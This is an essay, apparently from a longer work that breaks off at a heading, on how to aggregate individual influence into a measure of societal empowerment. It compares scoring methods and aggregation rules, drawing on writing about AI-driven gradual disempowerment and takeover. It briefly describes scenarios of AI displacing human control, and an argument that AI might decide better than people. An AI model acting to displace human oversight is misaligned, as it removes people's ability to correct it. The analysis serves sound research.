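# Aggregating individual influence into a measure of societal empowerment

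## What it means to call a society empowered

A measure of societal empowerment is a single value for how much influence the people in a society have. Influence means a person's capacity to affect what happens, whether or not they use it. A voter who stays at home still has influence, as does a landlord who has never evicted anyone. Influence belongs to particular people, or to groups acting together, but a statement such as "AI will disempower humanity" is about everyone. Supporting such a claim takes a rule for combining the influence of individuals and groups, which writers who make these claims often leave out. Welfare economists have worked on the same problem for incomes and wellbeing for about a century, and most of the candidate rules come from them. Interest in applying those rules to influence is newer, and much of it comes from the worry that advanced AI will take influence away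 from people.

Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025) give a prominent version of that worry in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose control of their civilisation without any AI system seizing it, if machines became the more competitive choice for almost everything a society needs done, from economic labour and decision-making to art and companionship. Institutions that no longer depended on people would have less reason to serve them, and the resulting "loss of human influence" would be large enough to count as an existential risk. They also want researchers to estimate how far disempowerment has gone, which requires a number or at least a ranking.

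Whether a society has lost influence depends on whose influence is counted. Suppose that over thirty years most people lose nearly all their say over the economy and the state, while a few hundred owners of AI companies gain more than anyone has ever had. Human influence may not have fallen at all if it means the share of events that some human steers, but it has collapsed if it means what a typical person can do. Kulveit and colleagues do not choose between these definitions when they state their claim about human influence, and they give no rule for weighing the owners' gain against everyone else's loss.

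The main objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay that its author describes as very rough, depends on this gap. The essay argues that when wages disappear, income goes to whoever owns capital, and by default the owners are a small fraction of humans. The people who formally run the state and the top AI companies also have strong reasons to keep their positions. So if AI systems reliably do what their owners want, the likely outcome is extreme concentration of power among humans. The author guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose out despite well-behaved AI are about a tenth as likely as either that concentration or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals. Someone who cares about the typical person could accept all of this and still call the outcome disempowerment, so the dispute is partly about how to aggregate individual influence as well as about what will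 happen.

Other writers have settled on a way of counting, at least by implication. The philosopher Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "disenfranchisement" for humanity's loss, as a species, of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Complete disenfranchisement in this sense would rule out even the whims of a single human dictator. It follows that a world with one dictator and eight billion subjects is not one in which humanity has lost its influence. Compare 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, an article from an organisation that gives career advice, on which AI-enabled concentration of power would mean the political disempowerment "of almost all humans". The two definitions give opposite verdicts on the dictator's world. (Bales has a separate term, "incapacitation", for people losing the power to get food and shelter, form social ties and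 build meaningful lives, and that one does apply person by person.)

The essay *human empowerment in an ai society* groups several of these cases under one word: power gathering in a few hands, every party losing control at once, as in an arms race none of them wanted, and human culture and ideas ceasing to shape the future. That grouping is reasonable for a list of concerns but too broad for a measure, because the arms race is a loss on almost any way of counting, whereas the verdict on a power grab depends on how one weighs the winners. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point about control. It defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, so one group can be in control while another has lost it in the same situation.

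Scoring a society's empowerment on a numerical scale does not remove the difficulty of aggregating individual influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) analyses the ways in which AI could lead to extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. For disempowerment, it introduces a score for effective human agency that runs from 0, no meaningful agency, to 1, strong effective influence. A score of 0.5 could describe a world where everybody has half of full influence, or one where half the people have full influence and the rest have none. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that the scale is uncalibrated and "leaves unresolved how influence is distributed among people", and that anyone using it for an actual assessment would have to specify this. The score is harmless as conceptual shorthand, but nobody could calculate it from facts about individuals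 without first adding a rule for combining them.

### The steps in any aggregate measure

Any aggregate measure that starts from individuals has to go through the same steps, whether or not its designers write them down. Heitzig and Potham (2026) state them explicitly in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They want an AI system to choose actions based on how those actions affect human power, so they need a formula that a machine could in principle compute, which leaves little room for unstated choices.

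Measuring societal empowerment starts with a score for each person's influence. Heitzig and Potham base theirs on how well a person could attain each of a wide range of possible goals, but there are other ways to calculate one.

The scores also have to be comparable. If a farmer's score counts the crops she could plant and a minister's counts the laws he could pass, they could both score 10 without having equal influence. Heitzig and Potham measure how attainable each goal is for each person on a scale from 0 to 1. They point out that this rules out a "utility monster", a person whose unbounded score would outweigh all the others. They also assume what they call anonymity, meaning that the measure depends on how many people have each score, not on who those people are. This commits them to treating equal scores as equal influence, which is only plausible if whoever builds the model has listed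 the same kinds of goals, in the same detail, for the farmer and the minister.

An aggregation rule is a function that combines all the individual scores into one value for the society. It determines whether gains for a few can offset losses for many. Heitzig and Potham treat the rule as a choice that "depends on what incentives we want to give the robot". Since disempowerment is their main worry, they choose a rule that gives the most powerful people very little weight. A designer with other worries could keep their individual scores and combine them with a different rule.

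Combining individual scores also requires deciding whose scores to include, such as whether to count children, people not yet born, or AI systems. Heitzig and Potham count only humans. They note that an AI system that does research and passes on its findings might gain more power than its users do, because only the system can understand some of what it found. Their measure would record only the users' gain. They expect further problems with population size, and with who counts as human, once the approach covers very large populations, and they leave both questions open. RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* replaces individual scores with a measure of membership, looking at how many humans belong to coalitions that can decide an outcome.

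Finally, measures differ in how they treat time. Heitzig and Potham first compute a value for the present, then combine such values along each possible future, and then combine the results across those futures. Sienicki and Sienicki instead separate the agency people have at a given time from the probability that they will avoid losing it for good, since a society can be in a bad state but have good prospects of recovery.

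Words like "disempowerment" describe a change, so using them requires a baseline. Bales's baseline is the influence humanity would otherwise have had. Another natural baseline is the influence people had before. Suppose AI makes everyone's influence grow, but more slowly than it would have grown without AI. People would then have more influence than in the past but less than they would have had without AI. An aggregation rule doesn't determine which baseline to use, so two people who agree on the rule can still disagree about whether society has been disempowered.

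### Five rules and three small societies

With the scores, the population and the date fixed, the choice of rule remains. Five rules, or families of rules, cover most of the ground:

- The total rule adds up everyone's scores.
- The average rule adds up the scores and divides by the number of people.
- A prioritarian rule gives a gain more weight the less influence its recipient has.
- Maximin ranks societies by the lowest score in each.
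- A threshold rule counts how many people fall below a set minimum of influence, and sometimes how far below it they fall.

Three imaginary societies of five people each illustrate what is at stake between them. The numbers below are options, meaning the effective number of outcomes a person can bring about. The number is "effective" because an outcome that someone can only sometimes bring about should count for less than one they can be sure of. A person with one option gets the same outcome whatever they do.

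| Society | Person A | Person B | Person C | Person D | Person E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Concentrated | 64 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One Left Behind | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 |

Compared with anyone in Equal, Person A in Concentrated has sixteen times as many options, and the other four people each have half as many. In One Left Behind, four people each have twice as many options as anyone in Equal, and the fifth has no choice. All three societies have the same number of people and are measured at a single moment on the same scale, so population and timing can't explain a difference between them.

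Which of the three is the most empowered? It is worth settling on an answer before working anything out, because the rules will disagree.

### Influence is not wellbeing

The table doesn't describe how well anyone lives. Person E in One Left Behind might be comfortable and content with the one outcome available, and Person A in Concentrated might be miserable. How empowered a society is and how good its people's lives are may be easy to confuse, partly because "empowered" sounds like praise, but they are separate questions.

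Empowerment and welfare do not always rise and fall together. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a future in which humans are numerous and materially prosperous but have permanently lost any meaningful say over where civilisation is going. They therefore track biological survival, civilisational capacity and agency separately. Heitzig and Potham consider an AI system that could hand someone the means to harm themselves. Having those means increases the person's power for the moment, and the system would weigh that increase against the power they might lose later by using them. Pain would count only if it reduced what the person could do afterwards, whereas a measure of welfare would usually count the pain itself.

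*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on disempowerment in people's everyday use of AI language models, makes a related distinction for individuals. In the paper's sense, people who see their situation accurately, know what matters to them and act on it can be empowered even if the world around them remains at odds with their values.

The distinction also matters for the argument about handing decisions to machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that such a handover is bad. It argues that humans are selfish and often incompetent, and that AI systems with the right goals might make far better decisions on people's behalf. Perhaps they would, but people could live better and still lose influence. Sienicki and Sienicki offer a reasonable test of whether people have lost influence, which is whether they can still challenge the decisions and revise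 the arrangements through their institutions. By that standard, a society can delegate a great deal and lose little influence, so long as it can take the decisions back.

A loss of influence also isn't necessarily bad overall. Bales mostly sets that question aside, but notes that a cruel dictator losing control of a society differs from a people losing democratic control. Under the total rule, the dictator's loss still lowers societal empowerment unless his subjects gain at least as much influence from it. Someone who finds that absurd probably wants the measure to reflect whether people use their influence well, which is a question for a theory of what is good or just.

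Because empowerment is distinct from welfare, some of the arguments for the rules welfare economists use to add up incomes do not apply to adding up influence. One familiar reason for giving more weight to the poor is that an extra hundred pounds does more for a poor person, who has more urgent things to spend it on, than for a rich one. That reason does not establish that a second option matters more to a person who has one than a sixty-fifth does to a person who has sixty-four, which would need an argument about influence.

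## Scoring one person's influence

An aggregate measure needs a score for each person, such as 64 or 2, based on that person's situation. There are at least three established ways to assign this score. Computer scientists have measured how much difference a person's actions can make to what happens next. Heitzig and Potham count the goals the person could reach. The philosopher Ian Carter measures how much action other people leave open to the person. The three methods can rank the same two people differently.

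### What a person's actions can change

Counting the actions available to a person is a simple but flawed way to score their influence. Good players of the board game Othello do something similar when they try to keep as many legal moves open as possible. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) starts from this idea but explains that a plain count fails because several actions may have the same result, and one action may have different results on different occasions. For example, turning a page with the left hand and turning it with the right are two actions, but both take the reader to the same page.

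Their solution comes from the theory of communication. It treats a person's actions as a message sent, and the state some steps later as the message received. The mutual information between the two, written I(A; S), is the number of bits that the later state S carries, on average, about the actions A. This depends on how often the person takes each action, so Klyubin and colleagues use whichever pattern of actions makes it largest:

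empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S) over all ways of choosing A

Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity. Because it is a maximum, it measures what people could do rather than what they do, which fits the definition of influence as a capacity.

Suppose someone has four buttons, each of which lights its own lamp. The lamps show which button the person pressed, so the capacity is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, or four options. If two of the buttons light the same lamp, only three results are possible, and the capacity falls to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. If all four light the same lamp, the capacity is zero bits, or one option. Unreliable buttons also lower the score. With two buttons and two lamps, where each button lights the wrong lamp one time in ten, the capacity is about 0.53 bits instead of 1, or roughly 1.4 "effective" options.

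In the original definition, S is what the agent later perceives. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, a neurosurgeon can see that you are able to make a particular neuron fire, but this adds nothing to your score if you never perceive the result. That is sensible for a robot learning to use its own body, but a measure of social influence should include what a factory owner does to a river he never visits. Defining S as the later state of the world includes such effects.

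A more serious problem is that channel capacity counts differences that nobody would care about. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) construct an extreme case in which a person has a higher capacity when they can reach none of their goals than when they can reach any of them. The person has four possible goals and three moves, and a machine controls which parts of the environment respond. In one arrangement, the machine blocks all four goals but lets the person flip seven switches that are irrelevant to them. Each move is then one of eight (flip a switch, or do nothing), so the capacity is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits, equivalent to 512 options. In the other arrangement, the switches are frozen, but the person can reach any of the four goals for certain. Only 13 distinguishable courses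 of events remain, so the capacity is log₂ 13, about 3.70 bits.

### How many goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham avoid the switchboard problem by starting from a list of possible goals, so they don't need to know what the person actually wants. Each goal is a set of states of the world in which it counts as attained. For each goal they calculate C, the discounted probability that the person would attain it if they pursued it. C is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if events end with the goal unmet. Otherwise, it is the average value of C over the states that might come next, multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a goal that someone is sure to reach in three steps has a C of 0.9³, or about 0.73.

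The individual score then combines these values:

I = log₂ (sum of C^ζ over all the goals)

The exponent ζ (zeta) is a number above 1. Suppose a person can reach any one of k goals they choose, with certainty and without delay. Each of those goals contributes 1^ζ = 1 to the sum, and goals out of reach contribute nothing. The sum is therefore k, and the score is log₂ k bits. Four such goals give 2 bits, 64 give 6, and a single goal gives 0. The sum inside the logarithm is the person's score in options.

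The exponent ζ determines how the score treats luck. For example, one person might choose between two sure outcomes, while another chooses which of two coins to toss, the first leading to outcome A or B and the second to C or D. The first person has 1^ζ + 1^ζ = 2 options. The second has 4 × (1/2)^ζ, because they can give each of the four outcomes at most an even chance. The two people would tie if ζ were 1, but any higher ζ puts the first person ahead. With ζ = 2, the coin-tosser has one option, the same as someone with no choice at all. Heitzig and Potham (2025) chose a ζ above 1 in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier version of their work, so that an AI system trying to raise people's scores would have a reason to reduce the uncertainty they face. Channel capacity, by contrast, is 1 bit for both people, because the outcome always reveals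 which choice they made.

Heitzig and Potham's axioms require only that ζ be above 1. They choose 2 for symmetry. A person who can pick any of k outcomes scores log₂ k, and could be said to have all the power while nature has none. If the outcome is instead a lottery over k equally likely outcomes whatever the person does, nature has all the power, and the score is (1 − ζ) × log₂ k. The two scores are equally far from zero only when ζ is 2. This argument is about the tidiness of the scale, and someone who thought that people cope well with risk could pick 1.2 without violating the axioms.

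Unlike channel capacity, the goal-based score can account for human error. Suppose a person choosing from a menu is twenty times as likely to pick the item they want as any particular other item. With ζ = 2, a menu of 19 items counts as about 5.3 options, the highest score for any menu size. A menu of 100 items counts as only about 2.8, because the person picks the wrong item most of the time. Channel capacity would keep rising with every item added.

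The weak point is the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variants than others, and that some are much broader, which can distort the scores and leave them open to manipulation. If one person's list has a single entry for living by the sea and another's has forty seaside towns, the second person could be scored as having forty times as many options for much the same freedom. In an appendix, they suggest that every possible state of the world could count as a goal, so the designer would not have to choose the list. But they had rejected a similar idea in their 2025 version, partly because the resulting set of goals would behave badly when someone refined the model of the world. That problem seems to remain, since somebody still has to decide how finely to describe the world.

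The two scores can disagree even in cases that nobody designed to separate them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with fifty situations in each. They ranked the situations by channel capacity and by a quantity that rises and falls with the goal-based score (at ζ = 1). The average rank correlation was 0.58, which means the two rankings put about four pairs in five in the same order. The set-up favoured agreement, because every outcome was somebody's possible goal and there were no useless switches.

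### How much action is open to a person

Carter's measure comes from political philosophy, where people often say that one person or society is freer than another. In *A Measure of Freedom*, Carter (1999) asks what such claims could mean. Cote (2021) explains in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* that Carter builds on a formula by the philosopher Hillel Steiner, in which a person's freedom is F / (F + U), where F is the number of actions that nobody prevents the person from performing and U is the number that somebody does prevent.

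The difficulty is counting actions. Garnett (2007), in *Ignorance, Incompetence and the Concept of Liberty*, quotes Onora O'Neill's argument that one can divide any liberty into as many smaller ones as one likes, so any set of liberties can be made to look as numerous as any other. A driver who puts an arm out of the window both extends an arm and signals a turn, and it isn't obvious whether that is one action or two. Carter follows Donald Davidson's theory of action, on which these are two descriptions of a single bodily movement.

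Carter gives a movement more weight the more space and time its foreseeable consequences take up, because counting only movements would leave out their effects. If I can start an avalanche by clapping my hands and you can't, my clap adds more to my freedom than yours does to yours, in proportion to the size of the avalanche. When two movements would produce the same events, such as firing a gun along the same path with either hand, Carter counts the shared events once.

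This puts everyone's score in the same physical units, but it's an odd measure of influence because the power to flood an empty valley could easily outweigh the power to decide a custody case. Steiner's fraction also gives someone with five of ten possible actions open the same score as someone with 500 of 1,000, so F alone would be more useful for comparing influence.

Carter also counts only physical prevention as making a person unfree. Garnett argues that adding up liberties makes sense only if ignorance and incompetence count as obstacles too, whoever caused them. Garnett's view fits influence better, whichever view of freedom is right, because a tenant who has a right of appeal but doesn't know how to use it is unlikely to change the landlord's decision.

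### Comparing one person with another

Carter (1995), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Freedom*, argues that different people's scores are comparable only if the measure is purely empirical. Many writers treat it as a matter of fact whether someone is free to do a particular thing, but let values affect how much freedom the person has overall. Carter thinks this is inconsistent and creates grave problems for comparisons between people. Counting each person's options according to that person's own values puts a monk's score and a gambler's score on different scales, while using one set of values for everyone requires somebody to choose the set.

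Carter gives a second reason in an interview, *Grounding Equal Freedom* (2021). He thinks freedom is valuable as such, apart from the value of the particular things it lets people do. For example, people's aims change, and they may want room to pursue aims they don't have yet. A measure that rates people as freer when their options are better would record the value of the options, and talk of "more freedom" would add nothing.

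The best-known objection comes from Charles Taylor's 1979 essay *What's wrong with negative liberty*. Taylor compares Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion but had few traffic lights. Only a minority of Londoners practised a religion in public, whereas traffic lights stopped huge numbers of drivers every day. If one simply counts the acts each restriction blocks, Albania might rank as the freer country. Taylor finds this absurd and concludes that judgements about freedom depend on which purposes matter to people.

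One possible reply is that two restrictions are too few for an overall comparison. A red light delays a driver for a minute but doesn't stop them from reaching their destination, while a state that enforces a ban on religion prevents meetings, publications and whole ways of life, and probably restricts much else. An empirical measure that covered everything might well rank Albania lower. I find this plausible for Albania, but it makes the right answer depend on how the count happens to turn out.

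Carter also distinguishes how much freedom a person has from how valuable that freedom is in terms of other things, and says that both matter. On this view, Taylor has shown that religious freedom is worth more than freedom from traffic lights, but not that it is a greater amount of freedom. Matthew Kramer proposes a compromise that multiplies the physical extent of action by factors reflecting value. Carter rejects it because the multipliers still depend on the value of being free to do specific things.

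Another response is to give up on measuring overall freedom and protect a list of important liberties, as John Rawls did. Garnett points out that this still requires measurement. A group that may assemble for five minutes a year on a mountain peak is free to assemble, but it does not have freedom of assembly in the ordinary sense. Judging whether it has enough freedom of assembly requires adding up its more specific liberties.

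Taylor's objection also applies to Heitzig and Potham's score. Their formula depends only on how attainable the goals are, so a 50% chance of getting a sandwich counts the same as a 50% chance of getting a fair trial. They suggest that a designer could weight goals by how likely people are to hold them, but a widely held goal may not be important. I think no score entirely avoids the question of which options matter. An empirical measure avoids judging each person's options but counts some trivial ones, and a goal-based measure leaves much of the judgement to whoever chooses the list of goals.

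*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) ranks one position above another when the first allows every future that the second allows, and more. Any score that never falls when futures are added is consistent with that ranking. Such scores can disagree only when each person can do something the other can't, such as when one is wealthy but housebound and the other is poor but mobile. Heitzig and Potham's score can depart from the ranking when it allows for human error, as in the long menu example.

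Each goal adds at most 1 to a person's options, so nobody can have more options than there are goals on the list. If the list has a million goals, the most powerful person possible has a million options, or about 20 bits. This cap is much tighter in bits than in options, where one such person could still match a million people who have one option each.

### Options, bits and shares

The choice between options and bits may look like the choice between miles and kilometres, but converting miles to kilometres never changes which of two total distances is longer. Here are the totals for the three societies of five people:

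| Society | Scores in bits | Total in options | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 | 10 |
| Concentrated | 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 72 | 10 |
| One Left Behind | 3, 3, 3, 3, 0 | 33 | 12 |

When each person's influence is counted in options and summed, Concentrated scores far higher than the other two and Equal scores lowest. When it is counted in bits, One Left Behind scores highest and the other two tie. The rankings differ, even though the situations and the addition rule are the same, because each doubling of a person's options adds one bit, however many options they start with. Compared with Equal, Person A in Concentrated has four doublings and the other four people have one halving each, so the gains and losses cancel in bits. In options, A gains 60 and the others lose 8 in total.

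A good reason to score one person's influence in bits is that the scores for independent choices add up. Someone who can choose freely among four jobs and, independently, among eight homes has 32 combinations, which score 5 bits, the sum of 2 bits for the jobs and 3 for the homes. Heitzig and Potham use this property to derive the logarithm. But the property concerns separate parts of one person's life, and it doesn't establish that doubling a powerful person's options is worth as much as doubling a weak person's. In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham called the choice of logarithm "somewhat arbitrary", because combining the scores across people would involve a further transformation anyway. That is fair if a designer chooses both steps together. But adding people's scores in bits without a further transformation is already a decision about distribution, because it counts every doubling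 equally, whoever receives it.

A third scale treats influence as a share of a fixed whole, as people do when they talk about who holds what fraction of the power. Divide each person's options by the society's total, and Person A in Concentrated has 64/72, or about 89 per cent, while each of the others has under 3 per cent. In Equal everyone has 20 per cent. The shares in any society add up to 1, and the average share among n people is always 1/n. Adding or averaging shares therefore gives the same result for all three societies, and only a rule that responds to how the shares are distributed can tell them apart. (Steiner holds that a group's total freedom really is constant; Carter disagrees.)

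Shares also don't reflect losses that everyone suffers equally. If all five people in Equal fell from four options to one, each would still have a fifth of the total. But if the total included influence held by anything other than the people counted, such as AI systems, the human shares could add up to less than 1, and their sum would fall as the AI systems' share grew.

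## Adding up and averaging

The simplest way to combine individual scores is to add them. If x₁, x₂, … xₙ are the scores of n people, then:

total = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

average = total / n

The totals of 20, 33 and 72 options for Equal, One Left Behind and Concentrated become averages of 4, 6.6 and 14.4 per person. Dividing every total by the same number of people doesn't change the ranking, so adding and averaging can give different rankings only when the population size varies.

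The main argument for adding is that it is impartial. Schmidt's doctoral thesis in philosophy, *Freedom and its Distribution* (2013), models this argument on utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing. If freedom is good whoever has it, and one more unit contributes as much when it goes to a judge as to a cleaner, then the best distribution is the one with the highest sum. (Schmidt later rejects the second premise.) A sum also reflects every loss. If someone with eight options in One Left Behind dropped to two, the total would fall by 6, but the maximin score would stay at 1 because that would still be the lowest individual score. Adding also avoids the need to decide how much extra weight to give the least powerful, which prioritarians must do and disagree about.

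Another argument for the average is one that the economist John Harsanyi made famous for welfare. If you chose a society without knowing which member you would be, with an equal chance of being each one, the average would be your expected score, and Concentrated would look like an excellent bet. But Harsanyi's argument is about utility, which is measured on a scale where a rational person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. The number of options isn't measured on that scale. A one-in-five chance of 64 options and a four-in-five chance of 2 averages 14.4, but many sensible people would rather have four for certain.

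When options are added up, one person's gain of one option makes up for anyone else's loss of one, however many options either of them has. In Concentrated, person A's gain of 60 options is more than seven times the other four people's combined loss of 8, and A would have needed only 12 options to keep the total unchanged. When bits are added up, one person's doubling makes up for another's halving, so A needs all 64 options to keep the total unchanged.

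The two rates differ much more in large societies. Suppose again that nobody can have more than a million options, and that everyone starts with four. One person who reaches the maximum gains 999,996 options, enough to offset the losses of 333,332 other people who each drop from four options to one. Measured in bits, that person gains about 18 and each of the others loses 2, so the gain offsets the losses of fewer than nine people. In a world of eight billion, the total number of options would stay the same if about 24,000 people reached the maximum and everyone else was left with one option, and so no choice. Keeping the total in bits the same would require about 800 million people at the maximum.

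### The influence monster

Robert Nozick attacked utilitarianism in 1974 with an imaginary "utility monster", who gains far more from every sacrifice other people make than they lose by making it. Total utility is then highest when everyone else gives up everything.

An influence monster would be someone unusually good at turning resources into influence. Suppose five people are to share £100,000. Four of them can turn each thousand pounds into one option, and the fifth, who has better contacts and more legal knowledge, can turn it into two. The total number of options is highest when she gets all the money. This is true however powerful she was to begin with, and it would still be true if she were only one per cent more effective than the others.

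One reply is that returns diminish. If a person's first thousand pounds buys more options than their fiftieth, then at some point extra money buys more options for the others than for her. If options grow with the square root of money and she is still twice as effective as the others, the total is highest when she gets half the money and the other four get an eighth each. If she is ten times as effective, though, she gets about 96 per cent. So diminishing returns stop her from getting nearly all the money if she is only slightly more effective than the others, but not if she is the sort of person Nozick had in mind.

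Counting in bits is a better defence. When a person's options are proportional to her money, being twice as effective adds one bit to her score, whether she has a hundred pounds or nearly the whole sum. Her talent therefore doesn't affect how different splits compare, and an equal split gives the highest total.

Both replies assume that money buys options at a steady or falling rate. Heitzig and Potham mention a plausible exception, which is paying others to make independent choices in one's favour. If an employer can dictate one yes-or-no choice to each of ten employees, she can bring about any of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and each extra employee doubles that number. Suppose there is enough money to pay ten employees. If one person gets it all, the total is 1,024 options. If two people get half each, each can bring about 32 combinations, so the total is only 64. This holds even if everyone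 is equally talented, so the total favours concentration even without a monster. Measured in bits, the total is ten either way, which gives no reason to prefer the even split. If one person could get slightly more bits per pound than the rest, maximising the total would again mean giving that person everything.

Chappell's *Negative Utility Monsters* offers utilitarians two other replies. The first is that people can't really imagine a life that gets better without limit. They picture someone a bit happier than everyone else, and correctly judge that sacrificing the world for that person would be a mistake. This reply doesn't apply well to influence, because there have been many absolute rulers and it is easy to imagine one. Heitzig and Potham's score does have an upper limit, but it can be very high.

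Chappell's other reply changes the example so that the monster begins in endless agony, and a resource that would spare an ordinary person a week of mild suffering would spare the monster a year of torture. Giving the monster all of a large stock of unowned resources now seems right. Chappell concludes that there is nothing wrong in principle with one individual's interests outweighing everyone else's, and that Nozick's case may simply draw on the familiar thought that benefits matter more when they go to the badly off. The same seems true of influence. Few people would object to spending heavily on the appeal of a prisoner in solitary confinement who would gain thousands of options on release. But if the original monster is disturbing because benefits to the badly off matter more, that is an argument for a prioritarian rule, and a defender of the total rule still has to explain the case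 away.

Returns might also diminish in another sense, because an extra unit of influence could be worth less the more a person has. Schmidt argues this about freedom. People with more options spend more time comparing them, regret more of the ones they turned down, carry more responsibility, and form higher expectations that their choices may not meet. These burdens are real, but they mostly reduce wellbeing, not influence.

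He also argues that freedom may be valuable as an ingredient of an autonomous life, as sugar is in a good biscuit, and tripling the sugar doesn't make the biscuit three times as good. Anyone who accepts this about influence can't simply add up raw scores, because the value of a unit then depends on who has it.

### Whether the total can change

Trying to raise the total amount of freedom makes sense only if that total can rise. Gray (1990), in *Aggregation and Distribution of Freedom*, calls the view that it can the variable-sum view and contrasts it with the zero-sum view, on which one person's freedom always comes at another's expense. If the zero-sum view is right, a government can only share out a constant amount as fairly as possible.

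Steiner defends the zero-sum view. His *How Free* (1983) illustrates its appeal with the young Marx's remark that press freedom still exists in a country with censorship, because the censor exercises it every day. Schmidt explains that, on this view, the sum of freedom in a society stays constant as long as the available space and material objects do. The view is easiest to believe about land. If I fence off a field, I gain exclusive use of it and you lose whatever use you had.

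In Schmidt's counterexample, one person breaks another's legs. The victim can then do far less than before, and the attacker gains nothing comparable. Better sanitation, by contrast, lets people do more by keeping them healthy. Both examples treat ability as part of freedom, which Steiner would dispute, but a measure of influence has to count abilities anyway.

Carter uses Steiner's own idea of freedom in an example about a room with space for ten people to stand. If a wall divides the room equally between two people, each can stand in five of the ten places, and the sum of their freedom is 5/10 + 5/10 = 1. If they share the room instead, each can stand anywhere except where the other is, so the sum is 9/10 + 9/10 = 1.8. Steiner could object that this counts most of the places twice, since two people can't stand in the same place at once. That is fair if we are measuring use of the places,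 but freedom and influence are both about what people could do, and each person could go to any of nine places.

The total also depends on people's habits. Sher (2015), in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, compares owning a bicycle with sharing one. If someone else has the shared bicycle a third of the time, a person who wants to go somewhere has a two-thirds chance of being able to. Sher adds that demand might actually overlap only a sixth of the time, with the bicycle unavailable the other sixth because people keep it in their rooms just in case.

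Suppose five neighbours have one bicycle among them and ten places to ride to, and we score each neighbour with Heitzig and Potham's formula, with ζ set to 2 and no discount for delay. If one neighbour owns the bicycle, she has 11 options, counting staying at home, and the others have one each, for a total of 15. If they share it but hoard it, the total is about 27, and if they stop hoarding, it rises to about 40.

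Sher also quotes Jeremy Bentham's observation that the law protects one person's liberty by taking away some of another's. If your neighbour has tied you to a tree, the legislator can free you only by taking away his liberty to do it. Bentham was right about this, but the liberty lost need not equal the liberty gained. Regaining the use of your arms and legs gives you far more options than your neighbour loses when he is forbidden to tie you up.

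The variable-sum view seems clearly right for influence in general. The zero-sum view is true of shares of influence by definition, and it is nearly true for any decision that only one person can settle, because two people can't both be able to guarantee their own choice of prime minister. If most of the influence worth having is over such decisions, raising the total will be hard and the distribution will matter more.

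### Maximising liberty as a goal

Even if the total can rise, maximising it may be wrong. Zwolinski (2013), in *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 2*, criticises the idea that libertarians want, or should want, to maximise liberty. He objects, as John Rawls and Nozick both did to utilitarianism, that adding up across people ignores that they are separate people, and so permits sacrificing some whenever others gain enough.

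Zwolinski gives the example of preventively detaining X, who is innocent but seems likely to kill or rob people in future. Locking X up takes away one person's liberty but may protect more liberty for everyone else, so someone who cares only about total liberty can't object in principle. Zwolinski considers the reply that liberty, unlike happiness, has a natural maximum. Murray Rothbard thought that if everyone is free to do all they will, there is no more liberty to be had and so no reason to trade one person's for another's. Zwolinski points out that no libertarian society offers that much liberty, because I would violate other people's rights by punching them or walking across their land.

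In *Responding to Zwolinski on Freedom*, Lester (2013) accepts that maximising liberty could require such sacrifices in theory but denies that it does in practice. He favours what he calls rule libertarianism, which he thinks removes the practical problem. He argues that we are all potentially dangerous, and that locking everyone up would impose on people far more than it protected them. But he would let others keep someone known to be a serious danger off their private streets, and perhaps even imprison them. He also accepts some small sacrifices. He would steal a gun to stop a murderer on a killing spree, for example, and let the gun's owner sue for damages.

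Lester also accuses Zwolinski of confusing liberty with freedom of action. In Lester's sense, only people imposing on one another reduces liberty, so the power to punch someone is not part of liberty.

Zwolinski anticipated the appeal to practice. Utilitarians make the same appeal for their own theory, and people who find it inadequate there have no reason to accept it here. That seems right in principle, but whether the sacrifices would be common is an empirical question that neither writer settles. Lester's definition can't make the total rule work for influence, because the power to impose on other people is a large part of influence. However, a measure is easier to defend than a political doctrine, because somebody can report that detaining X raised the total without recommending it, just as an economist can report that a war raised national income. Anyone who builds a machine to maximise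 the measure can't use that defence.

Zwolinski also doubts that adding up freedom makes sense. In *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3*, he considers the abolition of slavery in the United States, which freed about 12 per cent of the population. Abolition also took away the slaveholders' freedom to force people to work, restrain them and beat them. He thinks taking that freedom away was obviously right. But working out the net effect requires subtracting the slaveholders' loss from the freed people's gain, and he asks what the unit would be.

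Whether empowerment is counted in options or in bits, the total can fail to rise when enslaved people are freed. Suppose a slaveholder dictates one yes-or-no choice for each of ten people. As with the employer, that gives him 1,024 options, and the ten people have one each, so the total is 1,034. If the ten recover their choices, they have two options each and he has one, for a total of 21. In bits, the total is ten before and after. The example oversimplifies slavery, since free people can do many things that no owner could do through them. But it shows a real defect in adding up options, which is that controlling several people multiplies the controller's options.

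Heitzig and Potham rule out plain sums by assumption. They require that moving influence from a more powerful person to a less powerful one always raises the aggregate, and that some losses are too large to be offset by any gain to an equally powerful person. A total in bits fails the first requirement because moving one bit between two people leaves the total unchanged. It fails the second because a large enough gain can offset any loss.

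### An assistant, its user and a bystander

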